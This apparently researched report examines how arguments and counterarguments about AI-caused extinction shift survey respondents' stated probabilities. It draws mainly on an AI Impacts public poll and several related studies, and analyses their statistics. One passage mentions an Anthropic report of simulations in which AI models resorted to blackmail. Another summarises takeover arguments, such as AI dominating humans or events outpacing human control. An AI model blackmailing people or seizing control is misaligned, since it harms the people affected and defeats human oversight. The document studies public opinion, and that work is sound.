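# How counterarguments change people's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction

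## What the experiments ask and which effects they compare

A person's stated probability of AI-caused extinction, informally called "p(doom)", is the number or range they give for the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, a comparable loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers have answered survey questions like this since 2016, and pollsters now ask the general public similar questions.

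Some researchers measure persuasion by asking people how likely AI is to cause human extinction before and after they read a short argument that it could. A counterargument, which gives reasons to doubt the argument or its conclusion, may appear below the argument. In a small survey by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, estimates fell when counterarguments accompanied the arguments and rose slightly when they did not. Only about 40 people took the round with counterarguments, so the direct evidence for this pattern is very thin. Its meaning also depends on how AI Impacts worded the question and which answers it compared.

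### The wording of the questions

AI Impacts asked members of the American public how likely it was that, "if humanity develops very advanced AI technology", this "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered".

The question asks for the chance of extinction assuming that very advanced AI arrives. If a respondent answers 20% on that assumption but thinks such AI has only an even chance of ever arriving, her overall estimate of extinction from it is 10%. Another respondent may ignore the assumption and answer 2% because he expects AI progress to stall. The average includes both answers, although only the first assumes that very advanced AI arrives.

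The wording also doesn't specify how advanced "very advanced" is, or by when the catastrophe would have to happen. "Substantially disempowered" is even vaguer, since one reader may think of permanent subjugation and another of mass unemployment. This is a problem for any experiment that tests arguments. Someone who had pictured a better chatbot may learn from the argument that the question is about machines more capable than any human institution, and may then give a higher number without having changed their mind about how dangerous either kind of AI is.

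The questions for researchers are more precise on some of these points. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, giving each a randomly chosen version of the question. Respondents who got the general version estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second version specified the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version, while the other two had no time limit. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" ties disempowerment to the scale of extinction, which the public wording does not do. No version is explicitly conditional on advanced AI being built, so respondents have to account for that chance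 in their answers.

| Version of the question (2023) | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the mean for extinction through loss of control is 3.2 points higher than the mean for extinction from AI advances in general, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely. The 2022 survey produced a gap in the same direction. Naming a concrete cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A few words in the question moved the average of a technically trained group by about three points, without any argument. The time limit made less difference, as the 100-year mean is 1.8 points below the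 general one, a gap that chance could explain.

For another question, respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for the worst outcome was only 9%, even though the assumption should, if anything, raise the estimate. This may be because respondents had to divide the total among the other outcomes too.

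Critics have objected to the survey's framing, among them Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same 5% median as the whole group. This answers the worry that alarmed researchers dominated the sample, but the estimates are still sensitive to wording, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower among people who had seen example odds of rare events.

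Pollsters and individuals sometimes specify a time span. YouGov has asked Americans how likely humanity is to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Many published figures specify neither an outcome nor a deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9% and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

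### How high the answers run

AI Impacts published its latest survey of researchers, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. On the general question, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

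The doubling of the median overstates the change in answers, since the mean on the same question rose by only about two points. Just 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or above, so the median is barely in that group. Because respondents favour round numbers, a fairly small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The spread of answers is more striking. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as 1%, 10% and 25%.

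These figures are not a reliable guide to the view of the whole field in late 2026. About 10% of those invited took part, and the survey team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues it used to compile its list. A more recent survey of AI researchers, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result measures a policy preference and cannot be converted into a probability.

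The most direct recent evidence on public opinion is a poll that Politico published in September 2026. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Politico combined the top three categories to report that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

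None of these are probabilities that respondents stated. The 63% is a share of people, and the categories have no fixed numerical meaning. Someone who puts extinction at 5% could reasonably call that a significant risk, given what is at stake, while someone else might reserve "significant" for a risk of 50%. The poll shows that concern is widespread, but it provides no mean to compare with the researchers' 18%. Categories this broad would also miss many of the changes that the experiments are meant to detect, since a respondent who moved from 20% to 15% might well choose the same category both times.

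In other polls, the headline share varies with the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in late May and early June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The gap may partly reflect the polls' different dates and samples, but people can also be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely.

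Numerical estimates from the public are scarcer. In the AI Impacts survey of arguments, the average answer was 24% and the median was 11%. Because surveys of the public and of researchers differ in wording and sample, these figures are only weak evidence of whether the public is more or less worried than researchers.

### The three effects

Suppose an experimenter collects answers from several comparable groups. Let Y(A,C) be a group's mean answer, where A is 1 if its members read the argument and 0 if they did not, and C is defined the same way for the counterargument. The baseline, Y(0,0), is the mean answer of people who read nothing relevant.

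- Argument effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- Counterargument effect: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)
- Combined effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

The combined effect is the sum of the other two effects, because Y(1,0) cancels in the sum. A reversal occurs when the argument effect is positive and the combined effect is negative, meaning that reading only the argument raises people's stated probability above the baseline, but reading both texts lowers it below the baseline.

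In the following invented example, the mean stated probability is 20% at baseline and the argument alone raises it to 26%, an argument effect of +6 points. Only the strength of the counterargument varies.

| Counterargument | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(1,1) | Counterargument effect | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the argument | 20% | 26% | 23% | −3 | +3 |
| Cancels it | 20% | 26% | 20% | −6 | 0 |
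| Reverses it | 20% | 26% | 15% | −11 | −5 |

If a counterargument only undid the argument's effect, readers' estimates would return to 20%. In the last row they fall to 15%, and the extra five-point drop needs a separate explanation.

An experimenter who measures only Y(0,0) and Y(1,1) cannot tell whether a reversal has happened. A combined effect of −5 fits the last row, but it also fits an argument effect of −2 and a counterargument effect of −3, in which case the argument alone lowers readers' stated probability and the counterargument lowers it further. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring Y(1,0), the outcome for the group that reads only the argument.

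An average change and a count of how many people moved in each direction can both be accurate and still support opposite conclusions, so it matters which one a study reports. If one reader in ten goes up by 30 percentage points and the other nine each go down by 2, the average rises by 1.2 points even though nine readers in ten became less worried. Measuring change in percentage points also makes a move from 1% to 2% look tiny, although the respondent has doubled her estimate.

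### Asking people twice and comparing groups

The simplest way to look for an effect is to ask the same people before and after they read the arguments. Comparing each person's two answers removes the large differences between people from the calculation, which helps when answers vary as much as these do. Among researchers in 2023, the standard deviation on the general question was 23 points. With that much variation, the difference between two separate groups of 100 people has a standard error of more than three points, so an effect of two or three points would be indistinguishable from chance.

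People may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the text. They may have forgotten their first number, thought the matter over, or guessed which way the experimenter hoped they would move. With a slider, many cannot hit the same spot twice. A before-and-after study without a comparison group counts all these changes as effects of the reading.

Experimenters can instead deal with this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including any tendency to drift between a first and a second answer. AI Impacts did the same with question wordings, giving different versions to random subsets of researchers, so differences between the groups' answers come from the wording or from chance.

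Groups that were not randomly assigned may differ in ways that affect their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event for their estimates, using a version of the AI Impacts researcher question. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question included an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, respondents picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The comparison can't show how much of the 34-point gap is due to each difference. The audience's answers before the event are a much better baseline for its answers afterwards than the researchers' answers are.

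Drift can look like a reversal. Suppose three randomly assigned groups all start at 20%, and the group that reads nothing relevant drops to 16% when asked again. The group that reads only the argument ends at 21%, and the group that reads both the argument and the counterargument ends at 17%. Compared with their own first answers, these two groups moved by +1 and −3 percentage points, which looks like a reversal. Compared with the group that read nothing relevant, they are at +5 and +1, so the counterargument only weakened the argument's effect. The counterargument effect is −4 points in both comparisons because the groups drifted equally. Researchers can therefore show that counterarguments lower estimates even when there is considerable drift, but to show that counterarguments push people below their starting point, they need a group that answers twice and reads nothing relevant in between.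 The AI Impacts survey asked each respondent twice, but the people who saw counterarguments and those who did not took part in separate rounds and were not randomly assigned.

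## The AI Impacts survey with and without counterarguments

In August 2024, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, and Nathan Young published a list of ten arguments that AI could cause human extinction or take away humanity's control over its future. While preparing it, they polled members of the American public, at first to see whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to persuade other people. The first answers confused them because many participants read an argument that AI was dangerous, called it fairly compelling, and then lowered their estimate of the danger. Grace and Young ended up running four rounds, which they described on 4 September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

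They call it a "small and scrappy poll to satisfy our own understanding" and warn that it "doesn't involve careful analysis or error checking". They attribute the fall to the counterarguments included under each argument in the first round. The numbers are consistent with this, but other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

### How Grace and Young ran the survey

About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the main round. They came from Positly, an online service that finds participants for studies. In a comment under the AI Impacts blog post, one author said they had selected people for being in America and, as far as the author could recall, for nothing else. Grace and Young don't mention weighting the answers by age, education or politics, so the sample may differ from the American public in ways that affect the average estimate. A comparison of each person's two answers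 is less affected by this problem, although people who often take surveys may also react to a text differently from others.

The basic procedure had seven steps:

1. Participants gave their stated probability by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range.
2. They read one of eleven texts, either one of the ten arguments or a control argument about music.
3. They answered whether they understood it.
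4. They wrote what they thought of it.
5. They rated how compelling they found it, from 1 to 5.
6. They estimated the probability again.
7. They could add any further thoughts.

Each participant read only one text, so the survey measures the response to very little argument. The questions between the two estimates may also have lowered the second one, because having to write an opinion of an argument gives people a reason to look for its faults. All four rounds seem to have had these questions, so they can't easily explain why the rounds differed, but they could have affected the size of the change in every round.

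### An argument and its counterarguments

In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, each argument is a short series of claims with "selected counterarguments" underneath. The second species argument, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both discussed favourably, goes roughly like this:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are better at thinking and coordinating.
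2. If another "species" with superior abilities appears, it will therefore come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. AI will therefore dominate humans.

Three counterarguments follow:

- Human dominance may come from people's ability to share and store information through culture and artefacts, and owe little to the intelligence of individuals.
- Among animals, intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them.
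- Unequal abilities needn't lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

In the original wording, the argument takes about 55 words and the counterarguments about 95. Anyone who read this version would have spent most of their time on reasons for doubt, and would have read them last, with no reply. The ten arguments on the list have 20 counterarguments in total, but two of the arguments have only one each.

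The counterarguments also vary in quality. When AI Impacts shared the list on a discussion forum, one reader called them "consistently bad" and suggested others, including that today's AI models already have a sophisticated understanding of human motives because they learn from human writing. If that reader is right, fairly weak objections were enough to lower people's estimates. But the reader belonged to a community they described as devoted to promoting the arguments for risk. People new to the subject may judge the counterarguments differently and find elephants and beetles easier to picture than an AI system's goals.

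### How the estimates moved

Among people who saw counterarguments, three times as many lowered their estimate as raised it. In the main round, where Grace and Young left out the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it.

| | With counterarguments | Main round, without counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 500 |
| Lowered their estimate | 21 (52.5%) | 15% |
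| Raised their estimate | 7 (17.5%) | 20% |
| Gave the same estimate | 12 (30%) | 65% |
| Share of those who moved that went down | 75% | 43% |

The share of people who raised their estimate was nearly the same in both columns. With counterarguments, the share who lowered it was three and a half times as high, and the share who didn't change it was less than half as high. The counterarguments seem to have given many participants a reason to think the risk was lower than they had first said. If the counterarguments had only persuaded people to disregard the argument, more people should have kept their original estimate.

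People also changed their answers more often with counterarguments (70%) than without them (35%). Sliders could explain part of this gap, because AI Impacts found that participants who used them moved more in both directions. If the 40 people mostly used sliders and the 500 mostly didn't, more of the 40 would have changed their answer by accident. But accidental changes should go up about as often as down, so they would explain the amount of movement better than its direction.

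In the main round, AI Impacts also reports that estimates rose by an average of "about 1.3%" among people who read one of the ten real arguments. This almost certainly means 1.3 percentage points, since the answers were percentages, although Grace and Young don't say so. A relative increase of 1.3% would have raised an average estimate of 24% by only 0.3 points. To include people who pressed a button for a range, Grace and Young converted each range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. The geometric mean of 5% and 25% is about 11%.

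AI Impacts doesn't report a matching average for the 40 people who saw counterarguments, only that 21 lowered their stated probability and 7 raised it. These counts show a reversal in which direction was more common, but they don't establish a reversal in the average change. It is possible, though unlikely, that the 7 increases were large enough to outweigh the 21 decreases.

### How much of this could be chance

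Grace and Young don't report any significance tests. The calculations below use their published figures but are not theirs.

A sign test is the simplest way to check the split of 21 to 7. It ignores people whose estimates didn't change and assumes that each of the others was equally likely to raise or lower theirs. On that assumption, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.013), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the result depends on a few people. If two of the 21 had raised their estimates instead, the split would have been 19 to 9 and p would have been about 0.09. Grace and Young also hadn't planned this test. They noticed the fall because it surprised them, and they might have been just as surprised by some other pattern, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

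The rise in the main round is less certain than the fall, even though more than ten times as many people took part. Of the 500 participants, about 100 (20%) raised their probability and about 75 (15%) lowered it. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 or 0.07, depending on the method. Because the percentages are rounded, the true p-value could be anywhere from about 0.03 (102 up, 73 down) to 0.13 (98 up, 77 down). The main round therefore provides only weak evidence that a one-sided argument makes people more likely to raise their probability than lower it.

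It is hard to tell whether the average rise of 1.3 points was due to chance without knowing how widely the individual changes varied. Suppose everyone who changed their answer moved by the same amount. The share of people who went up was only 5 percentage points larger than the share who went down, so each would have had to move by 26 points to produce that average. The rise would then be less than two standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. But if people who went up moved by 14 points and people who went down moved by 10, the same average rise would be nearly four standard errors from zero and almost certainly not due to chance.

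Comparing the two groups gives stronger evidence than either result alone. Among people who changed their probability, 75% lowered it with counterarguments and 43% lowered it without them, a gap that would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Among all respondents, the share who raised their probability minus the share who lowered it was −35 points with counterarguments and +5 points without them. That is a difference of 40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16 to 64. Even the low end would be a substantial effect, but the interval is too wide to tell us much about the effect's size.

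These tests account only for chance. Without random assignment, anything else that changed between rounds could have contributed to the gap. The participants might have been different kinds of people, or have entered their answers in a different way. The mix of arguments might also have differed. With 40 people spread over ten or eleven texts, each text had only about four readers, so a couple of extra readers for an unpersuasive argument could noticeably affect the total.

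The order of events counts in favour of Grace and Young's explanation. After seeing estimates fall in the first round, they removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall in both of the rounds that they describe as having none. Their explanation implied that the fall would disappear, so it deserves more confidence than if it had only fitted the first round. However, the fall would also have disappeared if the first 40 people had been unusual, since later rounds would then have looked more normal with or without counterarguments.

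### The control argument about music

The control argument was a text about how AI could contribute substantially to music production. Grace and Young introduced it, like the real arguments, as "an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but it gave no reason to think so. Any change in people's answers after reading it would have to come from something else, such as the introduction, answering the questions, or inconsistency.

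Of the eleven texts, ten real arguments and a control, the control ranked ninth at raising people's estimates and third in how compelling people found it. AI Impacts sees this as "a bit of a blow" to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can recognise the difference.

The survey is too small to show whether reading a real argument raised estimates more than reading the control text about music did. Each text in the main round had only about 45 readers. The control's low rank is weak evidence that the real arguments worked better, because even if it had been exactly as persuasive as the other ten texts, it would have landed in the bottom three by chance 27% of the time. With so few readers, the two real arguments that ranked below it are also only weak evidence that real arguments didn't work better. In the two cases imagined above, the average change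 among the control's readers would have a standard error of about 1 to 2 points, which is as large as the average rise for the real arguments.

The survey had no group that read nothing relevant, so the control is its closest thing to a baseline. If the control's readers also raised their estimates by about a point, then most of the small rise in the main round had nothing to do with the reasons in the arguments. But the control isn't neutral, because being told that a text is about a threat to humanity might make some readers more worried, while others might conclude that the case for worry must be poor if this is an example of it. Grace and Young also don't report whether they ever used a version of the control with counterarguments attached or, if they did, how people responded.

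### Which arguments raised estimates most

Grace and Young describe the ranking in groups. The table follows their order, although the order of texts within a group has no significance.

| Group | Text | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI may speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
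| Highest | Loss of control via speed | AI may make events move too fast for humans to steer them |
| Middle | Second species | AI may dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems may pursue goals at odds with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People may hand most decisions to AI systems that are better at making them |
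| Low | Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work internally, so powerful ones may do unexpected and catastrophic things |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI may intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off |
| Low | Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and these generally bring a chance of large risks |
| Low | Control argument | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
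| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts frequently put a substantial probability on extinction or disempowerment |

According to Grace and Young, the most effective arguments were about normal human processes getting out of hand, followed by those about dangerous new agents. The ranking is weak evidence that talking about people misusing AI would persuade the public better than talking about AI as a rival species, because each text's results vary a lot by chance. At the average rates for the main round, a text with 45 readers would raise the estimates of 9, lower those of 7, and leave 29 unchanged. Even if all eleven texts were equally persuasive, the best and worst would typically differ by about 28 percentage points (12 or 13 readers) in the share of readers whose estimates rose minus the share whose estimates fell.

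A ranking by average change would also be sensitive to individual readers. One participant in the survey went from 26% to 0%. For a text with 45 readers, one drop that large lowers the average change by nearly 0.6 percentage points, almost half the average rise in the whole main round.

One result suggests that the ranking isn't pure noise. Grace and Young thought the worst real arguments were black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics, and all three ranked among the bottom four of the ten. In a random ranking, that would happen about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence that the public partly agrees with Grace and Young about which arguments are weak. The evidence would be stronger if they had published their guesses before collecting the answers, rather than alongside the results.

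The poor result for expert opinion surprised the researchers, because people often cite experts in public to justify concern about extinction. One likely reason is that the text mentioned a probability of about 5%, which was below many participants' own estimates. Expert opinion also came last in a poll on the discussion forum, although voters there judged how compelling the arguments were rather than giving estimates before and after reading them.

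### Why the ratings and the estimates disagree

All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3 on the five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good arguments from bad ones by their ratings. The ratings were only loosely related to the changes in people's estimates.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. Participants rated how compelling they found "this argument" without being told what it was an argument for. A reader could sensibly rate the music text highly because it argued convincingly that AI will help to produce music, while seeing no connection to human extinction. The high rating for the control would then show that people understood the text, which is nearly the opposite of what the authors worried about.

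Counterarguments make the ratings more ambiguous, because someone who saw an argument with objections underneath could rate the argument alone or everything on the page. A participant who thought the argument was good but the objections were better might give it a 4 and still lower their estimate without being inconsistent. Grace and Young had the impression that ratings, estimates and comments were harder to reconcile in the first round than in the fourth, and suggest that the counterarguments may have contributed.

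Other cases look more like confusion or carelessness. The participant who went from 26% to 0% rated the argument 4 out of 5 and wrote that some people feel AI could turn out badly, but that most expect it to be good for the future. This participant may have sincerely changed their mind after weighing both sides, or may never really have been thinking in probabilities. AI Impacts warns that many answers were hard to make sense of, especially if one treats the changes in probability as meaningful rather than as random noise.

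### Details missing from the published account

Grace and Young introduce the fall in estimates as a finding of the first round, and then give the counts of 21, 7 and 12 for when counterarguments "were included". They also mention that they cut the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, but they don't describe the third. This leaves at least two ways to divide up the roughly 70 people who weren't in the main round:

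- All 40 came from the first round. The second and third rounds then had about 30 people between them, and the third round's result is unknown.
- The third round also had counterarguments, and the 40 are the total for the first and third rounds. The second round then had about 30 people.

The second possibility would make the evidence more convincing, because Grace and Young would have included the counterarguments, removed them, put them back and removed them again. If estimates fell both times the counterarguments were present and rose both times they were absent, an unusual first group of participants would no longer be a good explanation. But the combined counts could also result from a large fall in one round with counterarguments and no fall in the other.

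Grace and Young's comparisons suggest that the main round was the fourth. If so, the second round had at most about 30 people. If they changed their answers as rarely as people in the main round did, only about ten changed theirs. A rise among so few people adds little to the evidence from the main round.

The post describes three answer formats but not which ones people used in each round. This matters because the format affected both the first estimates and how often people changed them. Grace and Young write that they "added" the control argument, so it may have been missing from the first round.

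The exact wording participants saw is also uncertain. The post refers readers to AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page last changed on 15 August 2024, two days after the list was published on the AI Impacts blog. The two versions differ slightly. For the expert opinion argument, the wiki gives 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign, while the blog gives a range from 0.4% to 5%. The wiki also includes captioned pictures, such as an orangutan with the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans, and lists well-known people who probably endorse most of the arguments. Any of these could make an argument more persuasive, and Grace and Young don't specify whether participants saw them. Because they ran the survey while still working on the list, early participants may have read drafts that differ from both versions.

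The post links to a Google spreadsheet with the data and everyone's written comments. An analyst might be able to use it to separate the rounds, calculate the average change for the 40 people who saw counterarguments, and compare only people who used the same answer format. Attempts to open the spreadsheet failed, so the calculations above use the totals in the post.

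## How far arguments for AI risk move people when no counterargument is shown

In the AI Impacts survey, estimates rose by an average of only about 1.3 points when readers saw arguments for AI risk without counterarguments, but an earlier study found an average rise about five times as large. A counterargument can reverse a rise only if the argument first raised estimates, and the larger the rise, the more the counterargument has to lower estimates to leave readers below the baseline.

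Those two studies asked for a probability, but neither had a comparison group that read nothing relevant. The randomised experiments had better comparison groups but measured agreement or ratings, not probability. The two kinds of result can't be averaged because a step on a rating scale doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. One reader might move from "disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree" when her estimate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and another when his rises from 5% to 30%.

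### The 2023 surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory

Alexia Georgiadis (2023) did an early study for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting American and Dutch adults through the online platform Prolific. Participants answered questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger of AI.

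In one question, participants gave the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The AI Impacts question has no such deadline. Across all 500 participants, the mean answer rose 6.8 points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, an increase of about half.

The 6.8-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the individual changes had a standard deviation of 30 points, which would be very wide, the standard error of the average change would be only about 1.3 points. The bigger problem is that everyone saw a warning about AI, so the rise includes any drift between the first and second answers that would have happened without the warning.

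The material itself seems to have had some effect, because videos in the study raised estimates more than articles did, apparently by 4.8 points on average (p < 0.01). Being asked twice should affect viewers and readers about equally, so it can't easily explain that gap. If half the participants watched videos, the average rise would have been about 9 points for videos and 4 for articles. Some or all of the 4-point rise among readers might have happened without the articles, and the study provides no way to check.

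Georgiadis asked the second set of questions in the same session and did not follow up with participants later. The Observatory's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds here, the lasting rise would be closer to 3 points than 7.

### Counting only the people who moved up

Georgiadis also reported how many people the material made more aware of the risk, using two measures. The first counted participants whose answer to the probability question went up. The second asked participants to rank the events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and counted those who moved AI up their list or added it for the first time. On the second measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware, depending on the item they saw, with an average of 40%.

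A rule like this can show an effect where there is none. Suppose a text changes nobody's mind, but people don't remember their first answer exactly, so 30 in 100 answer a few points higher, 30 answer a few points lower and 40 give the same answer. The average hasn't changed, but the rule would count 30% of readers as made more aware by the text. It also treats a rise from 13% to 14% the same as a rise from 13% to 90%.

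The rule would also have completely hidden the AI Impacts result, because nearly the same share of participants raised their estimate with counterarguments as without them, and the large difference was in the share who lowered it.

Another weakness of the ranking measure is that people may list AI only because they remember the news report. Someone who has just watched a report about AI destroying humanity will probably have AI in mind when asked to list things that could destroy humanity.

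A reader of the Observatory's summary objected to the counting rule and proposed using the average change instead. A member of the study's team replied that the paper also compares average changes between countries and surveys. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is the most useful number in the study because it is an average change and so includes people whose estimates fell.

*Effective AI Outreach*, an essay arguing for more public campaigning about AI risk, describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on educational material. Afterwards, 79% reported increased concern about catastrophic risks. That figure doesn't show how much their estimates of the probability of extinction changed. Someone could truthfully report more concern after raising their estimate from 2% to 2.1%, or without changing it at all, if the material made a familiar risk feel more vivid.

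### Headlines against no headlines

The largest experiments used very short messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. Their three experiments, run in 2024, had a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. One group saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

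These experiments had a control group, which before-and-after studies lack. People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential risks than the control group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about what would result if one reader in four had answered one point higher. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was 0.31, which is a smaller share of the scale. That difference was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run (adjusted p = 0.25).

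These capability ratings mix what AI will do with what it could do, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A reader could become more convinced that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe while still thinking it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity and added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years, also on a scale from 1 to 10. That question comes closest to a stated probability. However, the main text of their article gives estimated effects on likelihood only for immediate harms, so the study doesn't settle how far the headlines changed people's sense of how likely extinction is.

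Some of the effect may have had little to do with extinction. In the first experiment, the existential headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which the headlines weren't about, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12, which was not significant after the correction. If the spillover is real, the headlines partly made people think worse of AI in general, which would have raised their ratings of almost any bad outcome.

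Headlines also contain few reasons. Readers can learn from them that somebody is alarmed and roughly what about, but they can't follow the steps from advanced AI to human extinction in five headlines and their opening lines. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how alarming news affects people than of how arguments do.

### Several pages of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people far more to read. They mainly wanted to find out whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They edited the wording of excerpts from published articles to make four neutral packets, two about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. They added a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change people's views at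 all.

The reading packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. A hundred people without a background in computer science read it, and the researchers included the 97 who answered enough comprehension questions correctly.

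Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements about humans losing control to AI before reading, and with three others afterwards. Among Doomsday readers, who read several pages of warnings, average agreement fell from 3.21 to 3.07. Hou and colleagues classify this apparent slight drop in worry as inconclusive (p = 0.09).

The fall in agreement almost certainly happened because the statements changed. The first three included the claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions, which few people would dispute, while the later three included the much stronger claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the people who had read the warnings.

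| Packet | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, described in human terms | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, described without human terms | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, described in human terms | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, described without human terms | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

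Hou and colleagues tested whether agreement changed among people given the Doomsday packet, but did not compare that change with the changes for the other packets. The comparison is fair because they assigned packets at random. Agreement fell slightly in the Doomsday group, but it fell by about 0.2 points more in the two language-model groups combined, so the Doomsday packet raised agreement relative to those packets. Judging by the published p-values, this difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

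The size of the rise depends heavily on which neutral text serves as the baseline. It is nearly 0.6 points against the recommendation-system packets and 0.2 points against the language-model packets. People who have just read about film suggestions may picture something easy to switch off when a question mentions "AI systems". The language-model packets are closer in subject but not perfectly neutral either. They include an article about how nobody fully understands these models, and one of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. If that article raised its readers' agreement, the 0.2 points are an underestimate.

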